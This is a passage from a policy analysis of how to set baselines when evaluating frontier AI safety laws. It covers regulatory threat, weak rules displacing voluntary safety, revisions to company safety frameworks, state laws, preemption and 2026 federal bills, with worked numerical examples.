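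The simple version assumes that the company keeps its promise once the threat of a law is gone. Lawmakers who doubt this should demand more or pass the law anyway. It also assumes there is only one company. When many companies share the benefit of avoiding a law, each has a reason to let the others make the effort.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain how the threat of a law can lead companies to act voluntarily. Citizens have to organise to get a law passed, which is costly, so companies can avoid the law by doing just enough to make a campaign not worthwhile. Suppose citizens value each unit of safety at 1, a successful campaign would produce a law requiring 10 units, and the campaign would cost them 3. A company that volunteers 7 units leaves them nothing to gain from campaigning. If organising becomes easier and the campaign costs only 1,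 the company has to volunteer 9.

The three economists tested this idea on releases of toxic chemicals in US states. They couldn't observe the threat of regulation, so they used membership of conservation groups as a stand-in, reasoning that people who already belong to a group can organise more easily. Companies cut their toxic releases more where membership was higher.

This is reasonable evidence that companies respond to public pressure. It is weaker evidence that they respond to the threat of a law, because places with many conservationists may also have more customers who avoid polluters and more newspapers that report on them. Those pressures would continue even if no law were likely, so they belong in the baseline even when the analyst wants to exclude the threat. The British committee had much the same difficulty with tips.

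Some companies respond to the threat of a law by preparing for it, not expecting to prevent it. Suppose a carmaker can add a device for $50 during a redesign or for $90 afterwards, and sees no other benefit in having it. It will add the device early if it thinks the chance of a rule is above 56% (50 ÷ 90). If the government then drops the rule, the carmaker will probably leave the device in, as NHTSA argued about cameras, because customers have come to expect it and removing it could expose the company to lawsuits. A company that acted to prevent a law, by contrast, can reduce its efforts once nobody is proposing one.

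### Two baselines for the same law

An analyst can now describe the world without a law as one where companies still think a law may come, or as one where there is no prospect of a law. In the example with a 25% chance of a law, suppose lawmakers bargain well enough to get the highest level the company would accept.

| Baseline | Safety without the law | Safety with the law | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
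| No law, but the threat remains | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| No law and no threat | 2 | 10 | 8 |

The two estimates differ by 4, which is the effect of the threat. An analyst who credits a voluntary pledge with 4 and the law with 8 counts that effect twice, because the total improvement is only 8.

The right baseline depends on the decision. Lawmakers voting on a single bill need to know what would happen if they rejected it. If other bills would keep up the pressure, the threat remains and the bill adds 4. If rejecting the bill would convince companies that no law is coming, the threat disappears and the bill adds 8. Usually nobody knows which, and the analyst can weight the two by the chance *q* that the threat survives:

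*baseline = q × 6 + (1 − q) × 2*

If the chance is even, the baseline is 4 and the bill adds 6. This assumes that companies drop their extra effort as soon as the threat disappears. Any safeguards they would keep after that should stay in the baseline.

The baseline without a threat suits broader questions, such as whether a government's whole effort to regulate an industry has been worthwhile. It also helps in assessing a ban on future regulation, because the ban removes the threat. In the example, such a ban would lower safety from 6 to 2, but an analyst who looked only at the laws in force would find no effect, because the ban repeals none of them.

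This baseline needs a starting date. For cameras, the threat of regulation began by early 2008 at the latest, when Congress ordered the rule. With its lower estimate of 59%, the agency tried to describe 2018 as if Congress had never done so. That estimate is a fair basis for judging the act and the rule together, but a poor one for deciding in 2014 whether to issue the rule, because by then carmakers had already built cameras into many of their designs. For that decision, the right figure was probably closer to 73%, though perhaps a little lower if abandoning the rule would have slowed further adoption. NHTSA preferred the higher figure mainly because it thought market forces explained most of the growth, but it also pointed out that carmakers wouldn't remove cameras they had already designed in, whatever their original motive.

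The agency was right to publish both sets of figures. An analyst of a frontier AI law should do the same and explain which decision each set is meant to inform. The range between the two sets will probably be wider for AI, because AI companies can drop a testing or auditing practice more easily than a carmaker can redesign a car.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

A weak safety law can lower safety if companies respond by doing less voluntarily. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show this with a theoretical model of two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model and makes it safe to some degree. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine, and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

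In the numerical example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue equally, the results are as follows.

| Minimum required by law | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
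| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a law, the developer has a reason to invest in safety. If it added nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the developer's revenue would fall by half. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer can stop investing because the specialist has to make up the difference. The specialist accepts this because a tiny profit is better than leaving the market.

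The fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but other minimums lower safety further. With an equal revenue split, any minimum for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum, so safety can fall by up to about a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by continuing to invest. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum for the specialist lowers safety whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. They found the same effect in simulations where the companies also invest in performance.

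Binding both companies can work much better. In the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more than without a law. Each wanted the other to invest more, but neither could trust the other to do so. The law makes the commitment credible, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

Safety is 0.50 without the law, so an analyst who assumed that voluntary practice stays constant would wrongly conclude that a minimum of 0.49 does no harm. The baseline of 0.50 is correct, but the analyst's projection with the law is wrong because it is based on the assumption that the developer will keep investing.

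The numbers are not a forecast for frontier AI, because the model assumes that customers pay for safety and that a specialist can fix whatever the developer leaves out. The victims of an AI-assisted attack are mostly not the developer's customers, so developers probably invest less in safety without a law than the model implies, which leaves less investment for a weak law to displace. A specialist may also be unable to add safeguards that the underlying AI model lacks, which would make any displacement more harmful. The general warning still seems right, particularly for laws that regulate only the companies that use AI models and not those that build them.

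A weak law can also lower safety by ending the threat of a strict one. The company in the earlier example volunteers a safety level of 6 because it fears a law requiring 10. If lawmakers instead pass a law requiring 5 and consider the matter settled, the company no longer has a stricter law to head off, so it drops to 5. The law has lowered safety by 1 compared with a world in which the threat remained, but raised it by 3 compared with a world with no threat. Supporters and opponents of the law could therefore each cite a correct calculation while disagreeing about whether the stricter law still had a chance of passing.

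## What AI companies would do without the policy

An analyst has to find out what AI companies do now and judge whether they would keep doing it without the policy being evaluated. Current practice is manageable to establish, because most of the leading companies publish their own safety policies and several groups grade them. Judging whether it would continue is much harder, because the companies keep rewriting those policies.

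### What companies do now

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine leading AI companies. The institute collected public documents and survey answers on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, and a panel of seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F. No company scored above a C+ overall. Five had published a frontier safety framework (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and four had not (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai).

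*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* looks only at the frameworks, but in more detail. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises earned more than phrases like "we may consider". The best framework scored 34%, the worst 8% and the median 18%. A framework that combined the strongest provision from the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, so the difficulty of the subject cannot explain all of the low scores.

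| Company | *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Future of Life Institute, grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two rankings nearly agree, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because the institute's panel worked from SaferAI's indicators and evidence. SaferAI also scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, while the institute assessed its replacement.

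The index has critics. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that business customers add their own safety controls to models that anyone can download, so the index penalises the companies that release them. These are reasons to treat the grades as informed opinion, but they hardly affect the count of published frameworks, which anyone can check.

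Companies may also do things they don't publish. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without releasing the results (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that include testing before release. Some of this testing is mandatory, because Chinese rules already require many public AI services to pass a security assessment. An American law would not change those rules, so the baseline for evaluating one should include their effects. However, the rules mostly concern content and ordinary security, and do little about catastrophic risk.

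At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists twelve that did and six that did not, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Companies also do not always follow the frameworks they publish. xAI released Grok 4 without the safety documentation that its framework had promised.

The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. The Seoul Commitment Tracker, a separate scorecard cited by CSIS, gives Anthropic a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse. An analyst who counted only published frameworks would overestimate how well the companies have kept their commitments.

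### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good record of how a company's safety promises change, because the company numbers the versions and lists the differences between them. Anthropic published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

Under the first version, Anthropic would pause if a model crossed a capability threshold before the stricter safeguards were ready. The company described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

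Anthropic's promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that in 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, was broader and let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

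In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, called ASL-3, for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. These safeguards include classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. That month, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model added little to this risk. An analyst could cite these changes as evidence that safety practices were getting either stronger or weaker.

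On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the promise to pause. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do, such as maintaining the ASL-3 safeguards, from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic had previously set itself a future standard of security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model, but it now only recommends this for the industry. The company added regular risk reports and a roadmap of public goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

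Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high, and more powerful models came out before slower laboratory studies had finished. The company also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that some safeguards needed for more capable models might be impossible without collective action.

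Anthropic argues that if one developer paused and the others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic's old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could mean an expensive pause.

The complaint about politics only loosely fits the theory that companies do more when they fear a law, because Anthropic's problem was that it could not count on a law to bind its competitors. With no prospect of regulation, companies would have less to fear and less reason to expect others to match their efforts, so a baseline that assumes no such prospect would have to include both effects.

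Anthropic did not start the trend toward looser safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, published ten months before Anthropic's retreat, already let OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to competitors. One of the index's reviewers nevertheless thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", which may prove right.

Williams and Freund also disliked the new policy at first. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the retreat but not the new reports. They came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely and prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

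If Anthropic was unlikely to pause even when its old policy required it, that policy was a poor forecast of what the company would do. Suppose an analyst in 2025 gave a 20% chance that Anthropic would pause when required. The new policy could then have lowered that chance by at most 20 percentage points, whereas an analyst who took the old promise literally could record a fall of up to 100. Removing the promise could still matter, because breaking a public promise would have damaged Anthropic's reputation, which gave the company a reason to keep it.

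### Promises that depend on competitors

The remainder of Anthropic's promise to delay is in Appendix A of its current policy, which lists three commitments that depend on what its competitors do. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
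| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that it is safe | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk | Yes, as needed until it catches up |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

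The first two commitments do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it does not promise to. This gap matters because a close race seems likely, with Anthropic and OpenAI roughly level in November 2026. Every commitment also requires clear or strong evidence about competitors, and Anthropic expects it often won't have enough information.

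Williams and Freund describe the rewrite of Anthropic's policy as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The difference is greatest when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because the old policy then called for the strong safeguards, while the new one calls only for what Anthropic has promised to do regardless of competitors.

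Other companies have similar clauses. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* records that Google added one between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. In the Meta framework that SaferAI scored, a model crosses the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat. If another company's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's model might not cross the threshold.

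### Safeguards that became stronger

Companies have also become more careful, sometimes without promising to. In April 2026, two months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's new policy no longer mentioned cyber operations, so an analyst who relied on it would have missed a major safety decision.

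Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI then agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, test their models before release. According to CSIS, Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September went further.

It is hard to tell how much of this would have happened if companies had not expected a law. The White House was considering a government review of new models when the three companies signed their testing agreements, although its June order made the review voluntary. The Future of Life Institute also found that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos belongs in the baseline more clearly than these improvements, because the company's own policy did not require it and the White House became interested in reviewing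 models only afterwards.

Public criticism may also push standards up. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. Tegmark has an interest in believing this, and the grades give his claim little support. Of the eight companies graded in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, one improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. This comparison is rough because the institute added two indicators and a panel member between the editions.

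Customers and investors could have a similar influence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that they can use its scores to judge the risks they would be taking. This is plausible, particularly for businesses that build products on another company's model. However, the study presents this as a potential benefit and gives no example of a company that strengthened a safeguard in response to customers or investors.

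### The same law against three baselines

Suppose a law requires the six safety tests that developers already run on each new model. The law's effect after three years depends on what developers would have done without it.

| Practice without the law | Tests without the law | Tests with the law | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 6 | 6 | none |
| Declines | 3 | 6 | 3 more |
| Rises, and companies continue to exceed the minimum | 8 | 8 | none |
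| Rises, but companies treat the legal minimum as enough | 8 | 6 | 2 fewer |

A legal minimum of six tests does not stop a company that already runs eight from continuing to do so. The law does harm only if it changes how companies behave above the minimum, for example by giving managers an excuse to cut the other two tests.

If we assume that companies would have kept their existing practices without the policy, most of the American frontier AI laws passed so far would seem to change little, since CSIS found that they mirror what the industry was already doing. Legislators often dropped proposals that went further. For example, they removed mandatory outside evaluations from the California and New York bills, though Illinois kept them.

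A law that copies usual practice could still improve companies that do less, but California's law seems to have achieved little of this so far. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that xAI complies by publishing a "barebones framework" that describes its practices in cursory terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. Bullock wants stronger federal rules and so has a reason to stress the weakness of state law, but xAI's low scores in both studies are consistent with this account. In the example, the law requires a company to describe its tests, so a company that runs only two tests can comply by describing those.

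The constant baseline is also circular. CSIS thinks company frameworks and frontier AI laws developed together, with many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups involved in both. Today's practice therefore results partly from earlier attempts to regulate, which matters when assessing regulation as a whole.

The declining baseline has more evidence behind it, though most of that evidence concerns companies' promises. Between its February 2025 draft framework and the final version that August, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google replaced the names of the councils responsible for safety decisions with the phrase "appropriate governance function". SaferAI's researchers caution that a company can weaken its safety document while improving its practices, and the Mythos decision is an example of stricter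 conduct at a company that also weakened its promises.

A reasonable projection would assume that companies will weaken their promises about future models but, absent evidence of cuts, keep their present safeguards. Even under this projection, a law deserves credit only for preserving what it requires. California's law had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law did not prevent that change, so it had no visible effect on this point even though practice was declining.

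The evidence is weakest for the claim that companies treat the legal minimum as enough. xAI weakened its framework a month before California's governor signed the law, so it is not a clear example. A better argument is that California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which makes every precise promise a liability, so lawyers may prefer vague ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that detailed commitments may create this legal risk. However, companies' frameworks became fuller as the legal deadlines approached. A negative effect is worth testing as an alternative, but the evidence so far doesn't justify making it the main case.

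### Why companies cannot be projected one at a time

Many baselines add up separate forecasts for each company. This fails when companies' promises depend on one another. Suppose four developers have strong safeguards, and each has a 10% chance of weakening them within two years for reasons of its own. If the companies ignore each other, the expected number that keep strong safeguards is 3.6, and the chance that all four weaken them is one in 10,000.

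Now suppose that each company also weakens its safeguards if any other does. All four stay strong only if none of them moves first, which has a probability of about 66%:

*0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66*

If four AI companies each have an independent 10% chance of weakening their safeguards, the expected number that keep strong safeguards is 3.6. If one company's move would lead the other three to follow, the chance that all four weaken is about 34%. The expected number with strong safeguards then falls to 2.6, although no company has become more likely to move first.

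The effect of a law changes as well. Suppose a law binds only one of the four companies and makes it keep its safeguards whatever the others do. The law removes that company's 10% chance of weakening, and with it one of the four ways a collapse could begin. The other three now have about a 73% chance of staying strong, and the expected number of strong companies rises by almost 0.6, to about 3.2. An analyst who looked only at the company bound by the law would estimate an increase of 0.1, less than a fifth of the full effect.

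The real clauses mostly allow a company to weaken its safeguards without requiring it to, and OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than the competitor it is responding to, so the true figures probably lie between the two calculations. The example also assumes that companies respond only to bad news, but Anthropic has promised to respond to good news too.

Anthropic's second commitment applies only if every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for its safety, so one developer that cannot do this is enough to suspend the commitment. A law that brought that developer up to standard could therefore strengthen Anthropic's safeguards, even if the law did not cover Anthropic. An analyst who held Anthropic's behaviour constant would miss this effect.

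Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive have all expressed support for the option of slowing or pausing development. They would slow or pause only if several leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. No single country's law can meet those conditions, so a voluntary pause of this kind should have a very low probability in the baseline for an American law. The companies' stated support would matter much more for an international agreement that supplied the verification, since it suggests that they might resist it less.

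Because one company's safety decisions can affect another's, an analyst can write scenarios for the industry as a whole. In one, all the leading companies keep their safeguards. In another, a company falls behind, weakens its testing to catch up, and two others follow within a year. Estimating how likely each scenario is is difficult, but separate forecasts for each company depend on the same judgement without stating it.

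### What evidence would show which path is right

Repeated scores on the same criteria would help show whether company practice is rising or constant. If practice is rising because companies learn from each other, the median framework's score should move from 18% towards the 54% that a framework combining the best existing provisions would score. If practice is constant, the median will stay near 18% even as companies keep revising their documents. SaferAI plans to keep its method fixed, which makes its scores more useful for this than grades from a panel whose members and indicators change.

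Scores for companies' safety documents cannot establish what the companies would do without the policy, because the documents have been a poor guide to what companies do. Better evidence would include how many days outside testers get with a model before release, how much staff and computing power a company devotes to testing, and which launches it delays for safety reasons. Anthropic has promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and to disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous one. These reports could show an actual cut in safeguards soon after it happened. But Anthropic writes them itself, and the outside review it commissions about once a year checks only whether it followed its procedures.

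A company that weakens its safeguards may be responding to competition, or it may be settling for the minimum that a law requires. These two causes can look the same in a single company, but the pattern across companies should differ. If competition is the cause, safeguards should weaken at companies that the law does not cover as well as at those it does, and the decline may begin before the law passes. If companies are settling for the legal minimum, the decline should begin around the time the law passes or takes effect, and it should be concentrated on the subjects that the law regulates and at covered companies that used to do more than it requires.

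Analysts can also look for evidence that companies influence each other. When one developer weakens a safeguard, they can check whether others do the same within a few months and whether they cite the first company as a reason. OpenAI's framework makes this easier than most frameworks do, because it requires a public announcement before the company lowers its safeguards in response to a competitor. Even one such announcement would be strong evidence against forecasting each company's behavior separately.

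## Other laws: in force, pending and overridden

How safely companies behave depends partly on laws other than the one an analyst is assessing. A new testing law adds little if another law already requires the same tests, but it may add a lot if Congress is about to override that other law. When several laws take effect at about the same time, how much effect an analyst attributes to each depends on the order in which they are considered.

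### Two power plant rules, five days apart

On 10 March 2005 the EPA finalised the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which made power plants cut their emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. The equipment that removes these gases also captures some mercury. Five days later the agency finalised the Clean Air Mercury Rule. Because the interstate rule was already final, the agency included that rule's mercury reductions in the baseline for the mercury rule, which made the mercury rule's own estimated reduction much smaller.

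If the agency had issued the rules in the opposite order, the mercury rule would have received credit for more of the mercury reduction and the interstate rule for less, but the air would have been just as clean. The EPA accepts that no order is theoretically correct for rules issued simultaneously. It tells analysts to follow the rules' actual or legal timing where they can and to state the order they used. If the order greatly affects the results, they can also show the results for a different one.

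Whatever the order, the separate estimates should add up to the effect of the whole package, which the EPA calls the adding-up condition. Suppose that with neither a testing rule nor an audit rule, frontier developers would have 20 serious incidents a year, each causing $4 million of damage.

| Rules in force | Incidents a year | Damage prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | none | none | none |
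| Testing only | 12 | $32 million | $30 million | $2 million |
| Audits only | 14 | $24 million | $20 million | $4 million |
| Both | 10 | $40 million | $40 million | none |

Together, the testing and audit rules prevent ten incidents. If the testing rule comes first, it gets credit for eight of them and the audit rule for two. If the audit rule comes first, it gets credit for six and the testing rule for four. An analyst who compared each rule with a world that had neither would count 14 prevented incidents, four too many.

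The two rules also share $10 million of paperwork costs. Whichever rule comes second fails the cost-benefit test, because adding audits to testing prevents $8 million of damage for $10 million, and adding testing to audits prevents $16 million for $20 million. An agency that considered the rules in sequence would adopt only the first one it considered, even though the best choice is audits alone. The EPA recommends a single analysis for linked rules that an agency can issue together, assessing each provision both separately and jointly.

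Even a final rule may not last. In 2008 a federal appeals court struck down the mercury rule. The court also found the interstate rule unlawful but left it in force while the EPA wrote a replacement.

### When a court rejects the baseline

An agency can lose a rule by ignoring other laws. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, tried to apply federal securities law to certain annuities, which are insurance products whose returns depend on a stock index. The states already regulated these products. The SEC expected federal disclosure requirements to make the market more competitive and efficient.

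In American Equity v. SEC (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted the agency's reading of the statute but struck down the rule. The SEC had not assessed how well state law already informed and protected buyers, so it could not know what federal disclosure would add.

In 2025, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, ruled that the SEC had not properly considered the combined economic effect of two rules it adopted on the same day in October 2023. One rule required reports on loans of securities, and the other required reports on short sales, in which investors sell borrowed shares in the hope that the price will fall. The court sent both rules back to the SEC without striking them down.

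These cases are an imperfect guide to AI regulation because Congress specifically requires the SEC to consider efficiency and competition, and a future AI regulator might have no such duty. But companies can challenge almost any federal rule as arbitrary, and a federal AI rule would be easy to challenge on that ground if its analysis left out California's law.

### What frontier developers must already do

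Three states have passed frontier AI laws, and the EU regulates many of the same companies. CSIS and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* show that the four sets of rules are largely similar on safety frameworks and risk assessment but differ more on incidents and audits.

| Law | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used outside evaluators |
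| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Optional, with the same disclosure |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Required |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Depends on severity | Not required by the Act itself |

The EPA tells analysts to include every final rule in the baseline, even if it is not yet fully in effect, and to treat final state regulations the same way. By that standard, Illinois's audits belong in the baseline for a federal audit rule even before the first audit takes place.

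An analyst who includes a law in the baseline still has to estimate how well it will work. Bullock expects the Illinois audits to deteriorate because developers choose and pay their auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Auditors would then compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Bullock made this prediction before the system started, but the incentive is real. If Illinois's audits would catch 30% of violations and federal audits would catch 70%, the federal rule adds 40 percentage points. The analyst would overestimate that gain at 70 points by ignoring the Illinois law, or underestimate it at zero by assuming that both sets of audits work equally well.

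State laws could also weaken without any action by Congress. In December 2025 the president signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to CSIS, the order also outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. By contrast, the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

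The EU's rules cover more models and a wider set of harms than any of the state laws. They apply to developers that sell in Europe, and Congress cannot override them. A developer that has already written a safety framework for the EU can adapt it for another regulator at relatively little cost.

The safety benefits are less certain to carry over, because a developer could apply the EU's requirements only to models it offers in Europe. Analysts could follow the EPA's advice on international standards, which lets them assume that companies will meet such a standard without domestic action only if they can justify the assumption.

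### The federal proposals of 2026

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill drawn from the draft, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Trahan was among the cosponsors of this bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

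Senators from both parties were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a plan that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophes. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

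| Proposal | Main federal provisions | State laws it would override | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Published frameworks, incident reports, audits every six months by licensed auditors | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Similar duties that increase with a developer's size, and emergency orders against dangerous models | Laws that impose new duties on developers to disclose, audit or report catastrophic risks | No end date |
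| Senate talks, September | Duty to prevent catastrophic risks, and power to block unsafe models | State AI laws, with no text published | Not published |

The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years to publish a framework and to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they followed it. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, a licensed organisation would also judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

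None of these proposals became law before the November elections. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At the end of September, senators were still not certain to introduce a bill before the vote (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The Senate Commerce Committee's top Democrat proposed a plan for catastrophic risks on the same day that a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

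### What the elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) gives them 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, with a few races undecided. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass something stronger in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that Democrats cannot wait until 2028. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats would need five Republican senators to overcome a filibuster.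 To override a veto, they would need 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives if everyone voted.

A strong federal law is clearly more likely than it was in October, but it still requires either the president's signature or many Republicans voting to override a veto. Analysts evaluating another policy should therefore leave it out of the main baseline and include it in an alternative one.

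Broad preemption has become less likely. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, reports that the election result upended Republican plans to override state AI laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue even though a federal standard is now possible.

A state legislature can allow for this uncertainty directly. Take a state audit law that would prevent four incidents a year for four years, or 16 in total. If there is a 40% chance that Congress overrides it after one year, the expected number is 11.2:

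*0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2*

A federal law that replaces a state law might prevent some incidents, but it would do so whether or not the state had acted, so preventing them is not an effect of the state law.

Possible laws can also affect what companies promise voluntarily. The law firm WilmerHale expects more scrutiny from Congress and advises AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. If companies follow this advice, the prospect of regulation could make their public promises more cautious even while it encourages them to improve their safeguards.

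### When a federal statute replaces state law

If Congress passes a frontier AI law, the new regulator's analysts will have to choose whether to include the statute in the baseline. Leaving it out usually makes a rule's effect look larger, but can make the effect look smaller if the statute preempts state laws.

Suppose state laws keep serious incidents to eight a year. If Congress overrides those laws with a federal statute, incidents would rise to nine a year under the statute alone, but fall to five once the regulator adds its rules.

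| Baseline | Incidents without the rules | Incidents with the rules | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the statute, so state laws apply | 8 | 5 | 3 fewer |
| With the statute, which overrides state laws | 9 | 5 | 4 fewer |

If the baseline includes the statute, the rules get credit for repairing damage that the statute did. That is the right comparison for a regulator deciding whether to issue the rules, since the state laws are gone either way. Legislators deciding whether to pass the statute need a baseline in which the state laws are still in force.

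The FRONTIER Act could create a gap of this kind. Its preemption clause has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply immediately, while large developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. During that time, no state could require them to keep doing what California had required, though they might do so voluntarily.

The bill would also give the regulator 180 days to write several sets of rules, including minimum standards for frameworks and licensing requirements for auditors. The effects of these two sets of rules overlap, because licensed auditors will find more problems if the frameworks they check are more precise. Analyzing the rules together would avoid double counting and give fewer grounds for a challenge like the one in the Fifth Circuit.

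### Bullock's case against the draft

Bullock calls the Great American AI Act draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but argues that it would do more harm than good as written. That argument depends almost entirely on what would happen without the act.

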